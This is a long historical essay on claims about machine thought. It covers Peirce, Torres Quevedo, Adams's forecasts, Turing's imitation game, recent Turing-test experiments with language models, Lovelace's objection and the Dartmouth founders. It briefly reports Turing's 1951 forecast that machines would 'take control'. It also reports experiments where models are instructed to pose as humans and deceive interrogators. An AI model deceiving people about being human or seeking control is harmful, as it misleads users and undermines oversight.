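Suppose the premises are "all D is C" and "all C is B". A thing may or may not be B, C or D, which makes eight possible kinds of thing. If a capital letter means "is" and a small one means "is not", the eight kinds are BCD, BCd, BcD, Bcd, bCD, bCd, bcD and bcd. The first premise rules out BcD and bcD, and the second rules out bCD and bCd. Of the four that remain, only BCD has a capital D, and it also has a capital B, so all D is B.

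Jevons's machine did this crossing out for four letters, which have sixteen combinations. Each additional letter would have doubled that number. The machine displayed the combinations that were not crossed out, and the user had to find the conclusion among them, which Peirce thought much harder than drawing the conclusion unaided. He preferred a machine by his former student Allan Marquand, which needed two key presses for a simple syllogism, compared with ten movements on Jevons's.

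Peirce valued these machines as evidence of how much thinking any machine could do. He thought the principle was simple. If a machine is built so that B happens whenever A happens, and C whenever B happens, then A will lead to C, although nobody connected them directly. People reason in much the same way, he wrote, by imagining an arrangement and observing what follows. He counted every machine, and even a chemist's flask, as a reasoning machine in this sense.

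Peirce then named two "impotencies" that he believed every machine has. One is a lack of initiative. A machine cannot find its own problems or choose between possible procedures. His example was a theorem about ten straight lines, which the geometer Karl von Staudt had proved from a few premises by very simple reasoning that took 70 or 80 steps. Peirce could not see how a machine would find its way through the proof. Even if one did, he thought, it would do only the kind of thing its makers had designed it to do. He didn't count this as a fault, since "we do not want it to do its own business, but ours".

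Peirce's claim is close to Lovelace's remark that the engine could not originate anything, but it is easier to test because he named a task. Programs that search through possible steps have since found much longer proofs. His point about finding problems is harder to settle, since people can always say that a machine's choice of problem came from its makers.

The other "impotency" Peirce saw in machines was that they can do only what their makers built them to do. Jevons's machine could never handle a fifth letter, while a person with a pencil and enough paper has no such limit. Peirce was right about the logic machines, but his claim generalized poorly to "every machine". Babbage's Analytical Engine, which he had mentioned earlier in the same essay, could have done a new job with new cards.

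Peirce also considered the logic of relations, which covers statements such as "everyone has a parent". In this logic, the same premises can be combined in many ways, so he expected the first machine for it to need a person's guidance, like a hand loom with many shuttles. *Logical machines* (Amini, 2008) describes Peirce's remarks as a premonition of Alonzo Church's 1936 theorem that no mechanical procedure can determine for every statement of this logic whether it is provable. That is generous to Peirce, who saw no "great difficulty" in building the machine. But he had noticed that crossing out combinations, which always settles the kind of question Jevons dealt with, would not be enough for the logic of relations.

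In an undated manuscript, *Reasoning and Instinct*, Peirce wrote that logical machines do not, strictly speaking, reason, because they cannot criticize themselves or correct their own defects.

### Torres Quevedo's automata with discernment

Leonardo Torres Quevedo (1852–1936) was a Spanish engineer who designed airships and a cable car that still runs at Niagara. He came to automata through a device for steering boats by radio. In January 1914 he published *Essays on Automatics*, which proposed a new branch of the theory of machines.

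Torres wanted automata that do a person's work, such as a balance that picks out underweight coins. He was not interested in clockwork figures, which imitate a person's gestures and always repeat the same ones. Garrido (2003), in *El autómata con discernimiento de Torres Quevedo*, quotes his requirement that an automaton have senses, such as thermometers and compasses, as well as limbs and a supply of energy. Above all, it needs discernment, by which Torres meant that it must choose each operation based on what it senses now and, sometimes, what it sensed before.

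Torres set out to prove in theory that machines could do work requiring mental faculties, at a time when most people believed they could take over only manual work. *Leonardo Torres Quevedo (1852-1936)* (González de Posada and González Redondo, 2005) quotes his thesis that one can always build an automaton whose every act depends on circumstances, according to any rules the builder chooses. In his electrical method, each circumstance moves a switch, each combination of switch positions completes a different circuit, and that circuit's electromagnet starts the right action.

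Torres applied this to an old objection from the philosopher René Descartes, who had accepted that an automaton might speak, but not that it could speak reasonably. Torres asked his readers to imagine thousands or millions of switches, each with a position for every letter and punctuation mark. Any question would then correspond to one setting of the switches, and the electromagnet for that setting would play a recorded answer. He admitted that building the machine would be no simple matter, but it would in fact be hopeless. With 30 symbols there are more than 10⁸⁸ possible strings of 60 characters, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones for anyone to write all the answers.

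Torres thought Descartes was wrong to suppose that a machine must reason in order to answer reasonably, since its builder could do the thinking beforehand. He used this point to show how much a machine could do without thinking, whereas Lovelace had used nearly the same point to warn against expecting too much of the Analytical Engine.

He had already built an example, a chess machine from about 1912 that played a king and a rook against a person's lone king. Electrical contacts registered where the pieces stood, and an arm moved the machine's pieces. The grandmaster Luke McShane, writing in *The Spectator*, reconstructs the rules it seems to have followed. The three columns on the left of the board formed one zone and the three on the right another. If the enemy king entered the rook's zone, the rook crossed to the other side of the board. Otherwise, if the rook was more than one row from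 the enemy king, it moved a row closer. A few more rules brought up the machine's own king and determined when the rook should give check. These checks drove the enemy king back row by row to the edge. The machine always won, though not always in the fewest moves. It stopped playing after its opponent made three illegal moves.

Babbage's procedure would have searched for good moves, and so could in principle have played any position. Torres avoided the search by finding rules for one ending, and his machine could play nothing else. History-Computer quotes him as saying that it had "no practical purpose" beyond supporting his thesis. The machine did support the thesis, but the hardest part was finding the rules, which the builder had to know first, and for most games and most work nobody knew them. Menabrea had thought trial and error beyond the Analytical Engine. According to the encyclopedia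 article *Torres Quevedo, Leonardo*, Torres held that a machine could proceed by trial and error, at least when the rules for doing so were precisely known.

*Scientific American*'s supplement covered Torres in November 1915 under the headline "He Would Substitute Machinery for the Human Mind" (reproduced by History of Information), but the article was more careful. *From Analytical Engine to Electronic Digital Computer* (Randell, 1982) quotes it as saying that nobody claimed the chess player could think, and that its inventor claimed only that "the limits within which thought is really necessary need to be better defined".

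### Henry Adams and the year 1921

Unlike these writers, the American historian Henry Adams gave a date, though for a limit to thought in general and not for a thinking machine. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) dates his "Law of Acceleration", which he based on how quickly coal output doubled, to 1904. He went further in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated January 1, 1909, and published posthumously in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*.

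Adams borrowed his central idea from chemistry. Ice turns into water, and water into steam, at critical points that depend on temperature and pressure. He supposed that human thought was a substance that changed phase similarly. It had done so around 1600, when Galileo, Bacon and Descartes gave it a new direction, and perhaps again around 1900, after physicists had learned to think in terms of electricity. The Mechanical Phase was the 300 years in between.

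For the other phases he used a "law of squares", under which each phase lasts the square root of the number of years in the one before. By this rule, the Religious Phase before 1600 lasted 300², or 90,000 years. That was close to the estimates of anthropologists, few of whom, Adams wrote, would accept less than 100,000 years since the beginning of human thought. The Electric Phase would last √300, or about 17 years, and end in 1917. An Ethereal Phase of about 4 years, the square root of 17, would then "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

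Adams also considered a Mechanical Phase that lasted until 2000. The next two phases would then last √400 = 20 years and √20 ≈ 4.5 years, ending in about 2025. He called the effect on the last phase negligible. That phase is only a few months longer, but it ends more than a century later. Fisher and Severini mention 2025 but not 1921, which makes Adams look more farsighted than he was.

His arithmetic is correct, apart from some loose rounding, but the method does not work. The square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Adams counted in years, and other units give quite different forecasts from the same 300-year phase:

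| Unit | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | Limit of thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centuries | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |
| Decades | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Months | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |

The argument gives no reason to count in years rather than months. Counting in months would make the Religious Phase last more than a million years, so the agreement with the anthropologists also depends on the arbitrary choice of unit.

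The phases also add up to an endless stretch of time. After the phase of 4.2 years come phases of 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and no later phase is shorter than one year. Adams put the limit of thought in 1921 only because he stopped the series there, although earlier in the essay he had listed two further phases of substance beyond the ether.

His evidence doesn't support the law either. By his estimate, the power available to society doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900, but steady doubling never reaches infinity. The law of squares came from electricity, where it describes how a force weakens with distance, not how long anything lasts.

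Adams also did not make clear what would happen at the limit. He wrote that thought might settle into a long stationary period, or that people might gain control of cosmic forces. These outcomes are so different that hardly any event could have refuted him, though physicists did begin to rebuild their subject around quantum mechanics in 1925, four years after thought was supposed to have run out of possibilities. Adams said he was guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing", and left the real calculation to physicists. Fisher and Severini nevertheless treat him as a forerunner of Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who decades later based predictions of superhuman intelligence on the growth of computing power.

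### One machine for each task

Anyone who wanted to test a claim about mechanical thought in these years had to build a machine for that purpose. Jevons's machine worked out syllogisms and Torres's played chess, but neither could do the other's task. Testing whether a machine could find its way through Peirce's labyrinth would have required a third design.

Designs for general-purpose computers existed decades before anyone built one. In 1909 Percy Ludgate, a Dublin accountant working in his spare time, published a plan for a general-purpose machine that would store 192 numbers and take up about eight cubic feet, but he never tried to build it. Torres demonstrated a calculating machine in Paris in 1920 that took commands from a typewriter and printed the results. Randell thinks Torres could have built a general-purpose computer more than twenty years early if anyone had needed one and paid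 for it. The first American calculator to run from a program, the Harvard Mark I, began work in 1944.

In Britain, the Second World War created both the need and the funding for electronic machines. Randell's *On Alan Turing and the Origins of Digital Computers* connects the mathematician Alan Turing with a group that built a series of them during the war. Each machine had a special purpose, but the work led to several of the general-purpose computers that British engineers began after 1945.

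## Turing's forecasts and his answer to Lovelace, 1947–1956

Alan Turing (1912–1954) described a general-purpose computer in 1936, and after the war he helped to design and program real ones. He soon began to argue that they could think. In February 1947 he told the London Mathematical Society, "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience." In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, he described a contest in which a chess player tries to tell whether the opponent is a person or a set of rules that someone works through on paper. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, his best-known statement, appeared in the philosophy journal *Mind* in October 1950. His friend Robin Gandy recalled that Turing wrote the paper quickly and with enjoyment, and meant it more as "propaganda" than as philosophy.

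### The imitation game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to answer, so he replaced it with a game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, exchanges typed messages with the other two, and must decide which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper he gave the woman's part to a man, and most people who have run the test since have asked the interrogator to tell a human from a machine.

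Typed messages hide the players' bodies and voices, and the interrogator can ask about nearly anything. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and the player declines, claiming never to have been able to write poetry. In another, the player takes 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, when the correct sum is 105721. Turing explained later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes, since perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine. A third example is a chess problem with a king and rook against a lone king, the ending that Torres's machine had played.

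Turing admitted that the game might be unfair to machines. A machine might lose because it did something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what a person does, so losing would prove little. He called this objection "a very strong one", but thought it would not matter if a machine could play the game well. He also did not offer the game as a definition of thinking. In a 1952 broadcast, quoted by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking."

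Turing allowed only digital computers to take part in the game. He did not consider this much of a restriction, because any digital computer with enough storage and speed can do what any other can, given the right program. He could therefore ask whether a single computer, with more storage, more speed and a suitable program, could play the game well.

### The forecast and its arithmetic

Turing believed that "in about fifty years' time" people would be able to program computers "with a storage capacity of about 10⁹" to play the imitation game so well that "an average interrogator will not have more ..." of identifying the players correctly "after five minutes of questioning". The machine would therefore have to fool the interrogator in at least three games in ten. If it were indistinguishable from a person, the interrogator could only guess and would be wrong about half the time.

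His second forecast was that, by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". He described both forecasts as beliefs and admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for them. He thought the only really satisfactory support would come from running the experiment at the end of the century.

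He did explain the storage figure, which he measured in binary digits. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵. Turing favored the lower end and guessed that the brain used most of its capacity to retain visual impressions and very little for the higher types of thinking. He therefore said he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10⁹, "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹. The computer at Manchester, where he worked, held about 165,000, so 10⁹ was about 6,000 times as much. He thought a store of 10⁷ was already practicable.

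Turing did not think computers needed to be faster, because the parts he compared to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

The remaining problem was writing the program. Turing could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so filling a store of 10⁹ digits would take a million working days. He calculated that about sixty people could do it in fifty years "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket", which implies that each would work about 333 days a year. He concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable", and proposed a machine that people could teach.

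The date is the weakest part of the forecast, because the calculation with sixty workers assumes fifty years and nothing else in the paper explains why the job should take that long. The storage figure at least rests on estimates that somebody could check.

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio lecture of May 15, 1951, Turing (1951) argued that if any machine deserves to be called a brain, then any digital computer does. He went further that year in a talk in Manchester, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, saying that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*. Butler had inferred this from the growth of steam engines, while Turing, who gave no date, based it on the advantages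 a thinking machine would have over a person.

In January 1952 Turing debated the question *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* on the BBC with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). When Newman brought up a contest with "no questions barred", Turing replied that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance.

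Proudfoot concludes in IEEE Spectrum that it is a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the year 2000. That seems right, but he did expect machines to reach a lower mark by then. In 1950 he predicted that in fifty years a machine would be able to fool an average interrogator three times in ten after five minutes of questioning. In 1952 he predicted that machines would need a century or more to succeed in a much harder contest. The two forecasts are compatible and should be scored separately.

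### How the forecasts fared

Turing was right that computers would have room for 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes. By 2000 the disk of an ordinary home computer held many times that, but nobody had a program for it that could play the imitation game.

The programs that eventually played well were large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They needed far more storage and computation. One of them, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, consists of 405 billion learned numbers of 16 binary digits each, which take up about 6,500 times the storage Turing allowed. It performs roughly 800 billion arithmetic operations to produce each word or piece of a word. The Manchester computer, at about a thousand operations a second, would have needed about 25 years to do the same. Nobody has established the minimum, so a much smaller program might also be able to play the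 game, but Turing's view that computers were already fast enough looks badly wrong.

The forecast for 2000 failed. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) reviews the attempts to meet it. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's words into questions. In 1972 physicians found it hard to tell transcripts of PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient, from those of real patients. From 1991 the businessman Hugh Loebner sponsored an annual contest. It gave a bronze medal to the most humanlike program each year and offered $25,000 and a silver medal to any program that convinced half the judges. At first the judges could discuss only one topic, which the other party chose. The last contest was in 2019, and no program ever won the silver medal.

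Turing had written only that such a program "will be possible", so one could argue that the computers of 2000 might have run one if anyone had thought of it. Nobody can check this, and it would turn a dated forecast into only a claim about what was possible.

In 2014 the University of Reading held a contest to mark sixty years since Turing's death. Its organizers announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the test, after it convinced a third of the judges that it was human. They had taken Turing's 70% as the pass mark but, as Temtsin and colleagues point out, that figure was a forecast of how well machines would do by a certain date. Turing's standard for success was that the interrogator should be wrong as often as when the game is played with a man and a woman.

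The program also posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges a reason to excuse its poor English and its ignorance. Turing would have allowed this, since he said on the radio that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". Goostman did not pass the test, but it has some claim to have fulfilled the forecast, fourteen years late. The claim is weak because it rests on one small contest, in which the program barely met the organizers' own threshold.

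Better evidence came from language models. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) reported an online version of the test in which the interrogator talked to one partner, either a person or a program. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4, given the most effective instructions, to be human in 49.7% of games, compared with 22% for ELIZA and only 66% for real people. But this version is easier for a machine than Turing's, because the interrogator has no human to compare it with.

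The two researchers then ran Turing's three-player version and first reported the results in March 2025 in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). The details below come from the journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). The researchers recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a program, and after five minutes had to choose the human.

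Some of the programs received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, with some background about the game. Others also received a persona. The researchers told them to write like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Over 1,023 games, interrogators chose the program as the human this often:

| Program | Students | Online participants | Overall |
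| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With a persona, GPT-4.5 beat the real people it played against in both groups. LLaMA did about as well as the humans. The results for ELIZA show that the interrogators were not just guessing.

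Turing's forecast corresponds to 30% in this table. GPT-4.5 and LLaMA exceeded that overall even without a persona, so the forecast came true about 25 years late. He had set a low mark, since even ELIZA, a program from 1966, fell less than three percentage points short of it among the online participants.

Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result when they tried to follow Turing's instructions more closely. They set no time limit and also ran the game with a man and a woman, as he had described. With the man and woman, 16 of 37 interrogators (43%) identified them correctly. With a person and GPT-4-Turbo, 36 of 37 did. Games with the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, and only 4 of the 74 games ended within five minutes. The researchers argue that a five-minute limit is a misreading of Turing and discourages interrogators from probing further.

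The time limit probably does not explain the difference. Temtsin and colleagues found no sign that longer games led to more correct answers. Jones and Bergen later repeated their experiment with 205 new participants, who all had to play for 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which won 59% of its games, while LLaMA won 56% and ELIZA 17%. More likely, the results differed because Temtsin and colleagues tested an older model and told it to answer "in formal language", while Jones and Bergen's persona called for slang.

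These results also count against the longer forecast of 1952. Jones and Bergen's interrogators could type whatever they liked, and the machines had a good chance of fooling them only 73 years after the broadcast. A defender of Turing's 100-year forecast could ask for expert interrogators and several hours of questions, which Jones and Bergen also suggest trying. Unless such tests turn out very differently, Turing was too optimistic about the easy version of the game and too pessimistic about the hard one.

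### What passing the test shows

The results show that people in a short typed conversation often cannot tell a language model from a person. This matters, if only because people can use the models for fraud. The results are much weaker evidence that the models are intelligent, though some of the models are plainly capable in other ways.

The best reason to doubt the game as a measure of intelligence is that GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. A measure of intelligence ought to separate a program that could write working code and explain calculus from one that could do little but rearrange what people typed. Some interrogators told Jones and Bergen that they took ELIZA for the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect from an AI.

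The interrogators also rarely asked the kinds of questions Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned the style of the writing. Interrogators who chose a witness as human for not knowing something were among the most accurate, whereas in 1950 a machine would have seemed human because it could discuss chess and poetry. Bergen suggests in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

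GPT-4.5 could hardly be more human than humans, so even that needs a qualification. Jones and Bergen think the model matched what interrogators expected a human to be like. It also had instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old, and the real people might have done better with the same instructions.

A machine can pass the test even though its messages differ from a person's in ways that most people miss. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave software 557 pairs of transcripts from the 2025 experiment and asked which conversation was with the human. The people in the experiment had been right about 55% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time, and GPTZero, a commercial program that looks for statistical signs of AI writing, was right 89% of the time. The persona lowered Claude's accuracy from 96% to 59% but hardly affected GPTZero's.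 Some of the newer models may have seen text from the older ones in training, which would have helped them.

Turing seems to have expected machines to become good at the imitation game at about the time people began to say that machines think, but the two did not coincide. In 2000, anyone who said that machines think could still expect an argument. According to *RogueAI* (2026), language models now often pass for human in informal conversation, but most researchers do not conclude from this that the models are intelligent.

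### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

Turing spent much of the 1950 paper on nine objections to thinking machines. Several were denials of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X". He listed things people had offered as X, including being kind, having a sense of humor, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, and doing "something really new". He noted that people usually gave no reasons for these claims. He thought they were generalizing from the thousands of machines they had seen, nearly all of them ugly and built for one narrow purpose. Peirce had made roughly the same mistake when he generalized from Jevons's logic machine.

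The question of whether a machine could do "something really new" led Turing to Lovelace. Quoting from a book by the mathematician Douglas Hartree, he gave her remark that the Analytical Engine had no pretensions to originate anything. Hartree had added that this did not rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself" or learn, but that the machines built or planned at the time did not seem to have that ability.

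Turing agreed, and took Lovelace to mean that she had no evidence of such an ability. He also pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine. If any digital computer could originate something, the engine, though mechanical, could do the same given enough storage and speed and a suitable program.

He then answered two stronger versions of the objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied that nobody can be sure that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted" in them by teaching. The second was that a machine can never take us by surprise, and he replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency".

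The reply about surprise is the weakest. Turing admitted that the machines surprised him largely because he did his own calculations in a hurry, which is no evidence that they originated anything. A better example, elsewhere in the paper, is a small program he wrote for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another. He defied anyone to work out from its replies how it would answer a new number. Although other people could not predict its replies, the program still did only what Turing had instructed it to do. Neither example answers Lovelace's objection, since she expected the engine to produce numbers that nobody had worked out.

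Turing expected critics to attribute the surprise to "some creative mental act" of his own. He answered that being surprised takes such an act whether the surprise comes from a machine, a book or another person. This is true, but it doesn't show that the machine did anything creative.

He was more persuasive about why people deny that machines can surprise them. He thought they assume that a mind that learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. If that were true, working out consequences would add nothing. Mathematics best shows that it is false, since every theorem follows from its axioms, yet people may need centuries to find a proof. Anyone who says that a machine originates nothing because its results follow from what people put into it must say the same of mathematicians.

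Turing's last reply to Lovelace was about learning, which was also his alternative to having sixty programmers write the whole program. He proposed simulating a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". A teacher would use rewards and punishments, making the machine more likely to repeat whatever came just before a reward and less likely to repeat whatever came just before a punishment. These alone would convey very little information, so the teacher would also need to give it instructions in some language. The experimenter would try one child machine after another and keep the changes that helped, a process like evolution but faster. Turing had tried to teach one such machine himself, but thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

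Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He therefore found it strange to insist that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

One reply to this is that people still write the rules by which the machine learns and choose its lessons. Turing accepted that those rules never change, but said that the machine also acquires other, temporary rules as it learns. His point is a good one, because Lovelace's condition was that people must know *how* to order the task. Someone who orders a machine to learn may end up with one that does things nobody could have written instructions for. Engineers later built language models this way, using text and rewards instead of hand-written rules, and nobody could have written LLaMA's 405 billion numbers by hand.

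Still, the 2025 experiment offers some support for Lovelace's view. GPT-4.5 beat the humans only after people had told it what sort of person to imitate. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear humanlike, but may be less able "to figure out what it would take" to do so. The idea that machines need such instructions was still current in 2022, when the History of Science Museum introduced Lovelace's sentence with the comment that "computers can't think for themselves".

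Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci gave Lovelace's objection a more exact form in a 2001 paper, *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. They thought a program could pass Turing's test through its designers' trickery, so they proposed another test. A machine passes if its designers, even with time to study it, cannot explain how it produced some output from its architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions. The output must come from a process the machine can repeat, not from a hardware fluke. Turing's number program would fail because he could have explained every reply.

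This test deals with the weakness in Turing's reply about surprise, since a designer who was surprised only through haste can go back and do the calculation. But it measures how well people understand a machine. The engineers who train a language model can describe every arithmetic step it takes, but usually cannot say why those steps led to one idea rather than another. If the arithmetic counts as an explanation, no computer can pass. Otherwise, a model might pass by producing a dull sentence about the weather, because its engineers cannot fully explain that either. A machine's work would also stop being original once its designers understood it well enough, and by the same reasoning a complete theory of the brain would show that no person had ever originated anything.

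### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

It seems better to compare what a machine produces with what people already knew. Mathematics suits this well, because specialists know which methods their colleagues have tried, and a proof's correctness does not depend on anyone's opinion of the machine.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles in which each of many people must get one of a fixed number of colors. Each rule names two people and determines the second person's color once the first has one. If some coloring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find. A solver can give one person a color, follow the rules from there, and try another color if two rules clash. This method fails if even the best coloring breaks a few rules. The conjecture implies that, with enough colors, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which 99% of the rules can hold at once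 from puzzles in which at most 1% can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the conjecture on October 6, during a run of AI proofs of famous problems. The release included a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. The proof implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. Aaronson also reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

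Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine had no power of "anticipating any analytical relations or truths". Khot had conjectured this truth, but nobody had thought of the construction that proved it, so nobody could have known how to order a machine to use it. Her description of the Analytical Engine may still be correct, but the general claim that later writers drew from it, that no machine can originate anything, is false in her own sense of "originate".

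The model learned its mathematics from people, but so did Moshkovitz, and Turing's remark about seeds and teaching applies to both. A defender of the claim can still reply that a person had posed this problem 24 years earlier, though that is closer to Peirce's complaint that a machine cannot find its own problems.

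## The founders' forecasts, 1955–1970

Turing had allowed fifty years for a machine that could fool an interrogator in three short conversations out of ten. Several of the Americans who founded AI research in the following years expected much more, and sooner. They had computers to program and, by 1956, a program that could prove theorems. Later writers often quote their forecasts as a warning against trusting experts on AI. Most of the forecasts failed, but some were less extravagant than the usual quotations suggest, and one of the best known is probably not genuine.

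### The Dartmouth summer

In 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, wanted to bring together the few people working on thinking machines. He chose the name "artificial intelligence" and applied to the Rockefeller Foundation for funding with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the founder of information theory. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy et al., 1955) proposed that ten people spend two months on the subject. It was based on the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe learning and every other part of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to imitate it.

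"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) covered language, networks of artificial neurons, abstraction, creativity and machines that improve themselves. It said that existing computers might be too slow and too small for many of the brain's higher functions, but that the main obstacle, as Turing had also believed, was that nobody knew how to write the programs.

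The proposal gave no date for human-level AI. Its only forecast with a deadline was that a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems it listed in a single summer. McCarthy hoped to go further and have a model of a thinking machine "fairly close to the stage of programming in a computer" by the summer of 1956, as Judith Hertog quotes him in *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*. The foundation gave the group half of the $14,000 it had asked for.

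Grace Solomonoff reconstructs the Dartmouth meeting from participants' notes in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence*. It ran from about June 18 to August 17, 1956. About twenty people attended at least part of it, but only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff, who studied how machines could learn from probabilities, stayed throughout. On a typical day, between three and eight people attended. Fifty years later, McCarthy wrote in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that his hope of a breakthrough towards human-level AI "was not realized". He blamed the shortage of money and, above all, the participants' attachment to their own research.

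The summer did produce some useful ideas, several of them about avoiding the combinatorial explosion. After hearing about a chess program that IBM's Alex Bernstein was writing, McCarthy thought of what became alpha-beta pruning, in which a program stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already considered. Minsky suggested that a program for proving geometry theorems should draw a diagram and try to prove only statements that were true in it. Solomonoff's notes record McCarthy's view that speeding up search was the only real problem. The founders therefore knew about the problem that would cause many of their forecasts to fail, but they expected to solve it quickly.

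Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call the Dartmouth forecast wildly inaccurate, but think it would have seemed the most reliable one available at the time. "Wildly inaccurate" is a fair description of the hopes behind the proposal. The proposal's actual forecast was much weaker, "a significant advance" on "one or more" problems, and a generous judge could count alpha-beta pruning as such an advance.

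The conjecture is a claim about what is possible in principle, so a summer project's failure could not refute it. Shannon pointed out its practical weakness in a 1961 discussion quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of early AI forecasts. He said that a computer could imitate a brain only if someone could describe the brain exactly, which nobody could do. Language models later avoided this requirement by learning from examples, much as Turing had proposed.

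### How the Logic Theorist searched for a proof

McCarthy remembered Allen Newell and Herbert Simon as the stars of the meeting, although they came for only a few days. Newell worked at the RAND Corporation, and Simon taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. They had written the Logic Theorist with Cliff Shaw, a RAND programmer. The program looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic.

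The program dealt with statements built from letters and words such as "not", "or" and "implies". It started with a few axioms and had four rules for getting from one true statement to another:

- Substitution puts any expression in place of a letter, as long as it does so throughout the statement.
- Replacement exchanges "A implies B" for its definition, "not-A or B", or the reverse.
- Detachment goes from "A" and "A implies B" to "B".
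- Chaining goes from "A implies B" and "B implies C" to "A implies C".

These rules determine which steps are legal, but not which are useful. Anyone who applies them to the axioms in every possible way will produce an enormous number of true statements before reaching the one they want. The Logic Theorist instead worked backward from the theorem. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, followed its search for a proof that "p implies p":

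1. It first looked for a known statement that would become "p implies p" by substitution, and found none.
2. It then tried detachment, which needs a known statement of the form "A implies (p implies p)". It knew that "p implies (q or p)". Putting "not-p" in place of q gives "p implies (not-p or p)", and "not-p or p" is the definition of "p implies p". The program had its statement, with p as A, but now it had to prove p. Since p could stand for any sentence, true or false, this was a dead end.
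3. Finally, it tried chaining. It knew that "p implies (p or p)", so it needed only "(p or p) implies p". That was an axiom, and the proof was complete.

Each failed attempt could leave new subproblems, which the program added to a list and tried to solve in the same way. To keep the search short, it compared simple features of two statements, such as the number of different letters, before trying to match them. It attempted substitution in only about a tenth of the theorems it knew. Newell and colleagues called such shortcuts heuristics, meaning methods that often help but may fail.

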